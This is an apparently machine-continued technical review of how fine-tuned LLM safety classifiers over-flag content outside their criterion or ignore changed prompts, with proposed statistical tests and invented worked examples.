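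This is partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. When ShieldGemma passes an item involving another type, the benchmark records a miss, even though the guard followed its own policy. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the same inconsistency across many benchmarks and guards. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "Controversial", for content that policies may reasonably treat differently. On one strict benchmark, it matched the official labels more closely when "Controversial" counted as unsafe. A guard can therefore appear to flag too much on one benchmark but not on another.

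In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) came closer to measuring overflow. They took examples that broke a rule in the guard's policy and deleted only that rule. The correct verdict then becomes "safe", unless another rule covers the same content. Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover and colleagues fine-tuned to apply custom policies, did so in 36%.

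Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had weakened the model's ability to reason about policies. The result is consistent with this, but it compares different models of different sizes, and Li and colleagues were introducing a competing guard. Qwen3-4B was also much worse at finding violations with the full policy in place, with an F1 score of about 27% compared with DynaGuard's 57%, and a model that tends to answer "safe" has an advantage once "safe" is the right answer.

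They also deleted the entire policy, and all three models then answered "safe" to nearly everything. So DynaGuard's answers do depend on its prompt. It may have learned to flag anything that looks like a violation whenever the prompt contains a list of rules, although nobody has tested this.

Image guards show a similar pattern in *PolicyShiftGuard*'s example cases. Some guards recognised the risky element in an image but gave the same decision whether or not the policy allowed it, or put the image in a generic unsafe category. These cases were selected, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

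General models make such mistakes even without training as classifiers. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models on the same texts under separate criteria. One criterion covered harmful intent, and another covered practical instructions in the text itself. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" meets the first but not the second, because it contains no instructions. Llama 3.1, one of the open models, flagged it under both.

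On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the four models had accuracies of 90% to 94% on the original labels. But they got both labels right for only 6% to 17% of the texts where these two criteria required different labels. These labels aren't perfect, because they came from a formula applied to GPT-4.1's ratings of each text, but the majority view of five human annotators agreed with them on 82% to 98% of a sample, depending on the criterion. Some of the models' errors were missed violations.

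Nobody had fine-tuned these models to classify anything, so their excess flags can't be overflow. A fine-tuned classifier that flags excluded content may have flagged it before fine-tuning too, and only a comparison with the original model can rule this out.

### Other explanations for excess flags

Flags can increase after training without any change in the boundary, because training can raise every score at once. Martin and Roger plotted their models' log-odds before and after training and found that the original model was poorly calibrated, while the trained models' scores were more balanced. They say this partly explains why training on film reviews made a model surprisingly good at spotting hidden maths in a reasoning trace, a task on which its calibration had been extremely poor. If a model is initially biased against answering "1" and training removes that bias, it will flag more of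 everything, including benign cyber conversations.

A badly placed threshold has the same effect. Raising all log-odds by 2 and lowering the threshold by 2 produce identical decisions. Using a probability of 0.5 as the threshold for both models is therefore risky, because 0.5 may be strict for one and lax for the other. Raised log-odds and a low threshold also produce excess flags on benign transcripts from the trained category, whereas overflow need not.

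An ambiguous prompt is harder to rule out. When Hoover and colleagues tested Llama Guard on custom policies, they told it that responses "unrelated to the policy" were acceptable, but they also kept its standard list of hazards, from violent crime to elections, in the prompt. If a hateful response breaks none of the custom rules, one part of the prompt permits it and another forbids it, so a flag is weak evidence that the learned boundary is too broad. The cyber-harm prompt is similarly ambiguous because it opens by referring to harming "systems or people".

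Comparing the model before and after training helps, because the prompt is equally ambiguous both times. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, since training might have moved the model from the narrow reading of the prompt to the broad one. A conclusive test needs a prompt that excludes the adjacent category so plainly that independent readers agree it is excluded. Such a prompt is easier to write for some topics than others. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for policies given in the prompt, includes scenarios that would make poor overflow tests, such as deciding whether an advert for a health supplement has crossed from marketing into medical misinformation.

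Finally, the labels may be wrong. An evaluator might take harmful conversations from a chemical dataset and assume that the right answer under a cyber prompt is always "0". But Martin and Roger's chemical criterion also covers getting around the screening of chemical orders, and a user could do that by breaking into a supplier's computer. That conversation would involve both chemical and cyber harm, so a cyber classifier should flag it. Training might make the classifier better at finding these cases, and the wrong labels would make that improvement look like overflow.

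### Why a high AUC offers no reassurance

The usual test set contains only the trained category, so a classifier that flags all harmful chemistry could still score an AUC of 0.999 on it.

Adding a few chemical transcripts to the test set doesn't help much. Let q be the share of chemical transcripts among the negatives, the examples whose correct label is 0. AUC is an average over pairs of a positive and a negative, so

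AUC of the mixed set = (1 − q) · AUC_cyber + q · AUC_chem

where AUC_cyber compares harmful cyber transcripts with benign cyber ones, and AUC_chem compares them with harmful chemical ones. Suppose AUC_cyber is 0.99 and AUC_chem is 0.55, so the classifier can hardly distinguish harmful cyber from harmful chemistry (these numbers are invented). If 1% of the negatives are chemical, the mixed AUC is still 0.986. If half of them are, it falls to 0.77. The evaluator's choice of q determines whether the problem is visible, so the chemical transcripts need a result of their own.

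Even AUC_chem isn't enough, because it ignores the threshold. If harmful cyber transcripts have log-odds around 12 and harmful chemical ones around 6, the ranking is nearly perfect, but any threshold below 6 flags most of both groups.

### A test for overflow

The following procedure combines the comparisons that the rival explanations call for. It uses the cyber-harm classifier as its example.

1. Write a prompt that plainly excludes the adjacent category, for instance "Flag cyber harm only. Answer 0 for every other kind of harm, including chemical weapons." Use this prompt in training too. If the exclusion appears only afterwards, the test mixes overflow with a failure to follow a changed prompt.
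2. Collect harmful and benign transcripts inside and outside the criterion. With chemistry as the adjacent category, this gives four groups: harmful cyber, benign cyber, harmful chemical and benign chemical. Label all of them under the cyber prompt.
3. Score every transcript with the original model and with the fine-tuned one, using the same prompt.
4. Give each model its own threshold, chosen so that both flag the same share of benign cyber transcripts, such as 1%.
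5. Compare the two models group by group, both in how many transcripts they flag and in how far the log-odds have moved.
6. Repeat the test with categories at a growing distance from cyber harm.

Some of the benign chemical transcripts should contain long procedures, such as instructions for a school titration. Martin and Roger instructed their generator to make the assistant's answers to harmful requests detailed and step by step, so a classifier could have learned to flag detailed instructions. If the benign chemical transcripts are all short explanations, the test can't distinguish this rule from a general sensitivity to harm.

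Matching the thresholds in step 4 completely removes the effect of a uniform shift in scores. If training adds 3 to every score, the threshold that flags 1% of benign cyber transcripts also rises by 3, and every decision stays the same. The same is true if training stretches the scores but keeps them in the same order.

### A worked example

All the counts are invented. Each group has 1,000 transcripts. The original model flags 40 of the harmful chemical transcripts and 10 of the benign chemical ones. After training, with matched thresholds, it flags 430 and 15. The last two columns show what would happen if training had instead raised every score by the same amount, enough to flag 430 harmful chemical transcripts at the old threshold. The calculation assumes that the scores in each group follow a bell curve, with the same spread in all four groups.

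| Group | Correct label | Before training | After training, overflow | General shift, old threshold | General shift, matched threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cyber | 1 | 620 | 960 | 970 | 620 |
| Benign cyber | 0 | 10 | 10 | 226 | 10 |
| Harmful chemical | 0 | 40 | 430 | 430 | 40 |
| Benign chemical | 0 | 10 | 15 | 226 | 10 |

At the old threshold, a general shift would produce the same 430 flags on harmful chemistry. It would also flag 226 benign transcripts in each of the other two groups, and all of the increases would disappear once the thresholds were matched. In the overflow column, the increase remains after matching and is almost entirely in harmful chemistry.

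Both models scored the same transcripts, so the confidence interval depends on how many individual decisions changed. Let b be the number of transcripts that only the fine-tuned model flags, c the number that only the original flags, and n the size of the group. The standard error of the change in the flag rate is

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose b is 395 and c is 5 for harmful chemistry. The flag rate rises by 39.0 percentage points with a standard error of 1.57, and the 95% confidence interval is about 35.9 to 42.1 points. For benign chemistry, suppose b is 8 and c is 3. The rise is then 0.5 points, with an interval of about −0.1 to 1.1, so it could easily be due to chance, though the formula is rough for counts this small. The difference between the two rises is 38.5 points, with an interval of 35.3 to 41.7.

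These intervals treat the transcripts as independent, which synthetic transcripts often aren't. Martin and Roger's pipeline requested 15 conversations for each combination of user persona and scenario, and conversations from the same combination are likely to get similar scores. A common correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) · ρ, where m is the number of transcripts per combination and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 15 and an invented ρ of 0.3, the factor is 5.2, and the interval for harmful chemistry widens to about 32 to 46 points. The conclusion still holds with the wider interval, but it might not have if the rise had been only 5 points.

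The thresholds are uncertain too. With 1,000 benign cyber transcripts, a measured false positive rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. That error couldn't explain the result in the example. Assuming the same bell curves, loosening the threshold until it flagged 2% of benign cyber transcripts would raise the original model's flags on harmful chemistry from 40 to about 70. Detecting a smaller effect would require more benign transcripts to set the threshold, preferably separate from those used to report the result.

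Someone should read a sample of the 395 new flags before calling them overflow. If 20 of 100 sampled flags involved a real cyber offence, such as breaking into a supplier's ordering system, about 79 of the 395 would be correct.

### Why the log-odds matter as well

Flag counts can mislead when groups start at different distances from the threshold. Suppose training raised the scores of harmful and benign chemical transcripts equally and left the cyber scores unchanged. By the same calculation as before, flags would rise to 430 on harmful chemistry and 226 on benign chemistry. Flags would increase more on harmful chemistry only because those transcripts started closer to the threshold, though the difference might look like greater sensitivity to harm.

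If the classifier had learned to flag chemistry, or unfamiliar topics generally, the log-odds would have risen by the same amount in both chemical groups. It would still be flagging content that its prompt excludes, but a developer who assumed it had learned to flag harmful content would look for the wrong remedy.

Log-odds can also reveal a change that hasn't yet affected any decisions. If the log-odds for harmful chemical transcripts rise from −9 to −4 and the threshold stays at 0, the number of flags barely changes. But an operator who later lowers the threshold to catch more attacks could start blocking those transcripts too.

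But log-odds are misleading when training stretches the whole scale. Suppose training doubles every value, so that harmful chemistry goes from −2 to −4 and benign chemistry from −6 to −12. Harmful chemistry rises by 4 relative to benign chemistry, although the classifier still ranks the transcripts in the same order and makes the same decisions at a matched threshold. An increase in both measures is much better evidence of overflow than an increase in only one.

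### How far the boundary extends

A classifier that has learned "harmful" and one that has learned "dangerous technical instructions" would both flag chemistry, so telling them apart requires more distant categories. After chemistry, an evaluator might try plans for a burglary, then misinformation, and finally hostile film reviews, which are negative in tone but don't ask for help with anything. If the classifier flags chemistry and burglary at similar rates but doesn't flag the reviews, it has probably learned something close to harmful intent. If it flags burglary only at the original rate, the boundary is narrower and may depend on technical content.

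The lie-detector results show why it is risky to order these categories by intuition. Chess and ASCII characters have little in common as topics, but detection transferred between them because the models in both cases claimed to be unable to do something. It is safer to measure each category's distance from the training data, for example by testing how easily a simple word-based classifier can tell the new transcripts from the training ones. The evaluator should also fix the order before looking at any scores, because with only four or five categories it is easy to find an order afterwards in which the flags decline smoothly.

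Test examples should vary topic and format separately. A burglary plan in a two-message chat differs from the training data only in topic, while one in a coding agent's log also differs in format. If the classifier flags the first and passes the second, its boundary may still be too broad in topic but apply only to transcripts that look like the training data.

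## When do fine-tuned models ignore changed instructions?

The most detailed experiments on changed instructions used puzzles rather than classification. Researchers trained language models to push boxes around a grid or do sums with playing cards, then changed a rule in the prompt. These experiments still help explain sticking, because every training example had the same instructions and the tests changed them while keeping the same kind of problem. The solution to a puzzle also often shows which instructions the model applied, whereas a yes-or-no classifier can easily give the right answer for the wrong reason because it has only two to choose from.

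### The claim that supervised training memorises

The puzzle experiments began as a comparison of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, January 2025) argued that only reinforcement learning teaches a model rules it can apply to new variants of a task.

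Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B was trained on two tasks. In the first, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. The training prompts set the jack, queen and king all to 10, and the test prompts set them to 11, 12 and 13. In the second, the model had to navigate city streets, answering with compass directions in training and with directions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

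Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of computing power. In the text-only version of the street task, supervised fine-tuning cut per-step accuracy under the new rule from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. In the card game, supervised fine-tuning cut the success rate from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%.

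Reinforcement learning didn't always help, though. When Chu and colleagues applied it to a checkpoint that had already undergone too much supervised fine-tuning, the model kept using the training rule, and its performance under the new rule did not recover.

A fall from 80.8% to 1.3% could mean that the model had only memorised particular answers, or that it had learned to navigate well but still answered in compass directions.

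### Old skill, old instructions

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) designed a test that distinguishes these explanations. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Sokoban requires some planning because the player can't pull a box back out of a corner.

Two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were fine-tuned on 3,981 Sokoban positions, each paired with a correct next move found by a search algorithm. Every training board was a 6 × 6 grid with one box. The prompt told the model to answer "Up", "Down", "Left" or "Right", and the training answers contained only the move, with no reasoning.

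For the test, Lin and colleagues renamed the moves in the prompt, using either the numbers 1 to 4, the letters A to D, or the arbitrary symbols \*, &, 1 and M. The boards were no harder than before. Qwen solved 98% of the puzzles with the trained names and none with any of the new names.

This result has several possible explanations. The unfamiliar prompt might have left the model unable to play, or the model might have used the new names but mixed them up. Or it might have played well but kept answering with the old names.

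Lin and colleagues added a "fake" condition, in which the prompt shows the new names but the scoring program accepts only the old ones. A model that follows its prompt fails because it answers "1" instead of "Up". A model that is confused or mixes up the new names also fails. A model succeeds only if it chooses good moves and writes them using the old names, despite the prompt.

Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles in the fake condition. Since each puzzle requires a series of good moves, this can't be luck. The model could still read the board and plan almost as well as before, but it acted on the training instructions. Llama behaved the same way, with success rates of 92% on the trained names, 0% on all the new ones and 90% in the fake condition.

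The models could follow the naming instructions at the start, and fine-tuning overrode that ability, as the definition of sticking requires. Lin and colleagues found that the answers often used the vocabulary that the prompt allowed at the start of fine-tuning, but that this rate then fell rapidly. Success with the new names rose briefly as the models learned the puzzle, then fell to near zero.

Lin and colleagues call their explanation the frozen-prompt hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the model learns to use the board, which changes from one training example to the next, and to ignore the instructions, which never change.

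### What happens when the instructions vary in training

If this hypothesis is right, varying the instructions during training should fix the problem. Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the moves in every training example with four randomly chosen words and explained in the prompt which word meant which direction. A model that ignores this explanation can't reliably choose the right word, so it can no longer reach a low loss.

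With this change, Qwen's success rate rose from zero to 0.92 with letters, 0.89 with numbers and 0.84 with symbols, and its score in the fake condition fell from 0.93 to 0. The table shows these results and those for the other training methods Lin and colleagues tried.

| Model | Training | Trained names | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
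| Qwen | Answers only, varied names | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Qwen | With reasoning | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Qwen | With reasoning, varied names | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Qwen | Reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Llama | Answers only | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama | Answers only, varied names | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Llama | With reasoning | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
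| Llama | With reasoning, varied names | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Llama | Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0 |

Supervised fine-tuning on bare answers works well once the names vary, which is good evidence that the fixed prompt caused the failure. The models had also learned more than a longer list of names, because the training names were words and the test names were letters, numbers and symbols. But the experiment varied only the vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether these models would follow a different kind of change, such as a new goal for the boxes.

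The scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average across these and other tests. That choice couldn't explain a difference between 0 and 0.9. They also tried penalizing drift from the original model, which helped less than varying the names.

### The card game and its exception

Changing the rules of the card game is closer to changing a classification prompt. When a jack counts as 5 instead of 10, the same hand needs a different formula, just as the same transcript may need a different label under a new criterion.

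Llama behaved as the frozen-prompt hypothesis predicts. After training on bare answers with face cards worth 10, it succeeded on 71% of hands under that rule and on none when the prompt changed the value of face cards to 5 or 7. In the fake condition, where the prompt gave a new value but the scoring still used 10, it succeeded on 68%.

Qwen did not ignore the changed instructions. Its success rate fell by more than half, from 0.61 under the trained rule to 0.23 when face cards were worth 5 and 0.25 when they were worth 7. But it scored only 0.01 in the fake condition, so it hardly ever produced the formula that would have been correct under the old rule, and it still applied the new values a moderate share of the time.

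A low score under new instructions therefore isn't enough to show sticking, even when the model does well under the old ones. Two models with the same training data failed the same test in different ways, and Lin and colleagues don't explain why.

Varying the face-card values in training raised both models' scores to between 0.64 and 0.72 on tests where face cards were worth 5 or 7. But when face cards were worth 12, or 11, 12 and 13, neither model scored above 0.10. Those hands require arithmetic with numbers larger than any in the training data, so a model that uses the correct card values may still get the sum wrong. Chu and colleagues used the values 11, 12 and 13 in their test, so some of the failure they attributed to memorised rules may have been difficulty with unfamiliar numbers.

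### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on answers with written reasoning. To get the reasoning, they first trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task with reinforcement learning. They then kept only the examples of its reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

In the card game, reasoning nearly solved the problem without any variation in the prompt. Both models scored at least 0.90 when face cards were worth 5 or 7, and at least 0.83 with the larger values. Reasoning helped much less in Sokoban, where Llama solved at most 43% of the puzzles with new names and still solved 32% in the fake condition. One possible reason, which Lin and colleagues did not test, is that a solution to the card game starts by writing out the card values, which makes the model copy the new values from the prompt. In Sokoban, the name of the move matters only at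 the end. Combining reasoning with varied names gave scores of 0.95 or more on every renamed version of Sokoban.

The models trained with reinforcement learning never succeeded in the fake condition of Sokoban, but they scored lower when the names changed. Qwen fell from 0.90 to between 0.55 and 0.76, and Llama from 0.43 to between 0.10 and 0.28. A model that switched between old and new names during a puzzle could fail both tests, so a score of zero in the fake condition doesn't prove that the old names had no influence.

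The models trained with reinforcement learning first had a short round of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, because they earned almost no reward without it. Comparing them with the models trained on bare answers therefore doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of reasoning. Reinforcement learning did worse on every renamed version of Sokoban and every changed card value than supervised fine-tuning with both reasoning and varied names.

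Lin and colleagues tested only two tasks and two models, and the debate has continued. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, still accepts that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning, but tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data.

### Why classifiers can pass a renaming test

Single-token training with one fixed classification prompt is most like the "answers only" rows of the table, where the models completely ignored the new names. But Martin and Roger also renamed the answers, asking for "yes" and "no" instead of "1" and "0", and their classifiers did just as well.

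The difference may come from the scoring. Suppose a fine-tuned classifier is asked for "yes" or "no" and gives a probability of 0.95 to "1", 0.04 to "yes" and 0.01 to "no" (invented numbers). If it had to write its answer, it would write "1" and fail, as the puzzle models did. But a score that compares only the two permitted answers would give "yes" 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, which looks like a correct "yes". If Martin and Roger scored the new format this way, a strong habit of answering "1" would not have affected the result.

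The words themselves may also matter. "Yes" and "1" already have similar meanings, while nothing connects an asterisk with moving up.

### Judges that know only one way to judge

Judge models, which evaluate other language models' answers, are closer to classifiers than puzzle solvers are. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared four fine-tuned open judges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the fine-tuned judges had learned to pick the better of two answers, and others to grade one answer at a time.

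The judges did well in the format they were trained for and much worse in others. Prometheus was trained to grade single answers, and on its own test set its grades had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference grades, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When Huang and colleagues asked it to choose between two answers from another judge's test set, it was right only 25% of the time. When they had it grade the two answers separately and compared the grades, its accuracy rose to 54%. So Prometheus could compare answers better than its direct choices suggested, but the new instruction didn't bring out that ability.

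Huang and colleagues also prompted judges to assess one aspect of an answer, such as toxicity or factual accuracy, instead of its overall quality. This made almost no difference to Auto-J, another of the judges, which was right on 87.4% of a toxicity test with the specific prompt and 87.7% with its original one. GPT-4 reached 94.5%. On three tests of factual accuracy, Auto-J's results with the two prompts differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. When they prompted two other judges, JudgeLM and PandaLM, to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, both kept to their original output format.

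The evidence is mixed for their conclusion that fine-tuning turns a judge into a classifier for one task. On a safety test, the specific prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so the model still responded to its prompt to some extent. The comparison with GPT-4 also can't show what fine-tuning removed, because GPT-4 is much stronger than the models the judges were built from. Testing those models on the same aspects before fine-tuning would have been more informative.

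The more recent *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar material. Classifiers with 400 million parameters, trained to recognise unsafe prompts, all beat a prompted model with 8 billion parameters on the kind of data they were trained on. On jailbreaks, they all did worse than the larger model, and they flagged many more harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The tests changed the texts but not the instructions, so these errors aren't evidence of sticking.

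### Answering every request with a label

In a more extreme failure, a model keeps classifying when the prompt asks for something else entirely. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on classification tasks such as deciding whether an Amazon review is positive. They then asked the models to summarise news articles or write questions, with worked examples of the new task in the prompt. The models scored almost zero because they mostly answered with class labels.

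The models may have become unable to produce much besides labels, or the new tasks may have looked too much like the old one. Yang and colleagues noticed that the prompts for all their tasks started with the same characters, "###". When they repeated the experiment with prompts that began differently, the model trained on Amazon reviews still failed to write questions, but it started to produce summaries, so it had not lost the ability to summarize.

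In other cases, fine-tuning destroys an ability. *CLSGen* (2026) describes a model trained only on classification for many passes through the data. After the eleventh pass, most of its output was meaningless text. This isn't sticking, because the model is no longer applying the old task to a new prompt, but both failures would produce a low score on the new task.

Classification training doesn't always make a model ignore changed instructions. Martin and Roger's single-token training on cyber harm raised Qwen3-8B's AUC from 0.84 to 0.94 when the model reasoned in writing before answering, even though the training included no reasoning.

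### How far models resist definitions without fine-tuning

Models show some resistance to instructions even before they are fine-tuned for a task. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models on five collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. The models first classified the comments with only the category name in the prompt. The researchers then added the official definition, four labelled examples or both, and also tried automatically optimised prompts.

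These additions corrected only 34.8% of the initial errors on average. The rate ranged from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for Mistral-Small-24B, and larger models weren't consistently easier to correct. The additions corrected 51.8% of errors made with a stated confidence of 60% to 70%, compared with 20.8% of those made with over 90% confidence.

Casanova and colleagues call this "decision stickiness". It differs from sticking in fine-tuned classifiers because the definitions had to override the models' general idea of toxicity rather than a training criterion.

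Adding the right definition changed 11.3% of the labels on average and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Per 1,000 comments, it corrected about 65 labels and introduced about 48 new errors. Definitions from other collections shifted the results as expected. With a narrow definition of hate speech, the models flagged too few comments, by about 12 percentage points, and with a broad definition of toxicity in gaming, they flagged too many, by about 13 points. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so it did not indicate when a definition was wrong for the data.

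Not every uncorrected error is a failure to follow the definition. One definition borrowed from another collection gave 82.6% accuracy, slightly better than the official definitions, which suggests that some labels don't match their own definitions. The uncorrected errors probably also include the most ambiguous comments.

Even a model that hasn't been fine-tuned may not follow a new definition perfectly, so the original model's answers are the baseline for sticking, as they are for overflow. The puzzle models responded much less to new instructions than this baseline would suggest. Changing the instructions shifted their success rate in the fake condition by a few percentage points at most.

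The link between confidence and resistance may also help explain how fine-tuning makes models more likely to ignore changed instructions. Single-token training pushes log-odds far from zero on the transcripts it covers, so the same change of prompt may no longer be enough to change the answer, as in the additive example. Casanova and colleagues measured the confidence that models reported in words, not their log-odds, so their results support this explanation only indirectly.

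### What similarity has to do with it

Martin and Roger suggest that sticking happens when the test data closely resemble the training data, as they did for the French question. Lin and colleagues' puzzle results fit this. They tested their models on the same kind of board as in training, changing only the names of the moves in the prompt, and the models kept almost all of their old behaviour. Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that the wording around the text also matters, because making the prompt look less familiar partly restored an ability that had seemed lost.

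But similarity alone doesn't cause sticking. The models trained with varied names were given exactly the same boards and followed the new instructions. Familiar material seems to cause sticking mainly when the instructions never varied in training, and even then not always, as Qwen's results in the card game show.

The evidence that unfamiliar material protects against sticking is weaker. It comes from the coding-agent logs, where Martin and Roger saw no sticking, but their new question about dangerous actions overlapped with the old one about cyber harm. A classifier still flagging cyber harm would flag many of the agents' dangerous actions and so appear to follow its new prompt. A question unrelated to harm, such as whether the agent was writing in Python, would show which question the classifier was answering. Unfamiliar material also causes other errors, as it did for the judges and the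 small safety classifiers.

When an operator changes the prompt, the transcripts usually stay the same, and that is the situation in which sticking is most likely.

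## How do you test whether a classifier follows a changed prompt?

The easiest test is to reword the prompt and check that the classifier does as well as before. The classifiers that Martin and Roger trained did just as well with a paraphrased prompt, and with "yes" and "no" as the answers. The two answer formats agreed more closely after training, and this also held with the paraphrased instructions. Martin and Roger conclude that training made the model better at the task itself, not just at one format.

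The results support that conclusion, but they can't reveal sticking, because a classifier that ignores its prompt would pass both tests perfectly. Suppose a classifier has learned the training criterion without error and applies it under every prompt. If d is the share of test items whose correct label differs under the new prompt, then

accuracy under the new prompt = 1 − d

A good paraphrase changes no labels, so d is 0 and the accuracy is 100%. The closer agreement between formats may mean either that the classifier understands both formats better or that its answers depend less on the prompt than before.

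The same problem affects an experiment on much smaller models in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*. Raja and Vats (2025) fine-tuned three versions of GPT-2 with one prompt to judge whether film reviews were positive, then tested them with two others, one phrased as a question and one with "good" and "bad" as the answers. Accuracy stayed high with all three prompts. Without fine-tuning, it fell sharply when the answers were "good" and "bad". Raja and Vats take this as evidence that fine-tuned models "internalize task semantics beyond surface form". But all three prompts ask whether the review is positive, so a model that used only the review would have scored just as well. A more informative prompt would have asked something else about the same reviews, such as whether the film was a comedy.

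### Transcripts whose label changes

A test for sticking therefore needs items on which d is large. The evaluator takes transcripts like those in the training data and labels each one twice, once under the trained criterion A and once under a new criterion B. Only the transcripts on which the two labels differ show which criterion the classifier is applying.

For the cyber-harm classifier, A could be the original cyber criterion and B could be "Is the user French?" The table gives invented counts for 200 transcripts of each kind, all scored with the French prompt.

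| Transcript | Label under A | Label under B | "Yes" before training | "Yes" after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, French user | 1 | 1 | 190 | 198 |
| Harmful, other user | 1 | 0 | 18 | 170 |
| Benign, French user | 0 | 1 | 188 | 80 |
| Benign, other user | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The labels differ in the two middle rows, which cover 400 transcripts. Before training, the model gave the A answer to 30 of them (7.5%), 18 harmful ones from other users and 12 benign ones from French users. After training, it gave the A answer to 290 (72.5%), 170 harmful and 120 benign. As in the test for overflow, the figure from before training is the baseline.

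With only two possible answers, every mistake in the middle rows is the A answer, so a confused classifier that guesses at random gives the A answer half of the time. The puzzle experiments avoided this problem with the fake condition, in which a confused model would rarely produce the correct solution under the old instructions. Here, the 95% confidence interval for 290 of 400 is about 68% to 77%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing can't explain the result. The outer rows are further evidence against guessing, since the classifier got 394 of 400 right there and a guessing classifier would get about half wrong.

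The middle rows have to include both harmful transcripts from users who aren't French and benign transcripts from French users. If the evaluator asked the French question only about users who aren't French, the correct answer would always be "no", and a model that answers "no" to everything would get a perfect score. On the full test, the same model gives the A answer to none of the harmful transcripts in the middle rows and to all 200 of the benign ones. Its total is 50%, the same as for a model that guesses, so the evaluator should report the two rows separately.

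You can also use the table to compare transcripts that have the same correct answer but differ in whether they are harmful. Before training, harmfulness raised the rate of "yes" by 1 percentage point among French users and by 4 points among the others. After training, the increases were 59 and 83 points. Nationality still changed the rate of "yes" after training, by 14 points among harmful transcripts and 38 points among benign ones, down from 86 and 89. So this invented classifier sticks, but it doesn't ignore its prompt completely. All of these differences would be zero for a model that always answers "no".

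An ordinary test set can easily hide the problem. If the two labels differed on only 5% of the transcripts, and the classifier got everything else right, its accuracy would be

1 − 0.05 × 0.725 ≈ 96.4%

Few operators would worry about a classifier with that score. In a test set of 800 transcripts, the labels would differ on 40, and the classifier would get 29 of those wrong. Even if an evaluator looked at those 40 separately, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

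### Finding enough of these transcripts

Small policy changes affect few transcripts, so an evaluator may have to search for affected transcripts or write them. It is safer to choose them by hand, or with a model that is not being compared, and to have someone check the correct label under each prompt. If the evaluator instead runs the original model with both prompts and keeps only the transcripts on which its answer changes, the comparison is unfair. The original model will seem to follow the new prompt almost perfectly, and some of the apparent damage from training will come from the selection.

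Synthetic data makes it easier to fill all four rows. In Martin and Roger's cyber data, each of the ten user personas could appear in both harmful and benign conversations. Anyone using a similar pipeline could make half the personas French. Nationality and harmfulness would then be unrelated, as long as the conversations reveal where the user is from. If French users appeared mostly in harmless conversations, the classifier could answer the French question fairly well by reversing its old answers.

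When Martin and Roger asked the French question, the trained model kept answering "yes" on transcripts with cyber harm. A bias towards "no" can't explain that result, but a general bias towards "yes" could. A full version of the test would therefore also report the model's answers on benign transcripts, particularly those from French users.

### Deleting the rule that was broken

"Is the user French?" is a useful test because it has nothing to do with harm, but few operators would switch a classifier to such a question. They are more likely to add or delete one rule in a long policy. Li and colleagues' May 2026 test, described earlier, deleted only the violated rule. The verdict then became "safe" in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% for the same model with written reasoning, and 36% for DynaGuard-8B.

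These models differ in size, so it is hard to attribute DynaGuard's low figure to guard training. Li and colleagues could have avoided this problem by including DynaGuard-4B, which is the same size as Qwen3-4B and was tested elsewhere in the paper.

The figures also depend on which cases go into the denominator. Li and colleagues describe the rate as the fraction of the "unsafe subset" whose verdict correctly changes to "safe". If the denominator is every violation, and any "safe" verdict after the deletion counts as a success, the test rewards models for missing violations. Two invented guards, each tested on 100 violations, show how badly this could mislead:

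| | Guard M | Guard N |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged with the full policy | 30 | 90 |
| Still flagged after the rule is deleted | 30 | 45 |
| "Safe" after deletion, out of all 100 | 70% | 55% |
| Changed to "safe", out of those first flagged | 0% | 50% |
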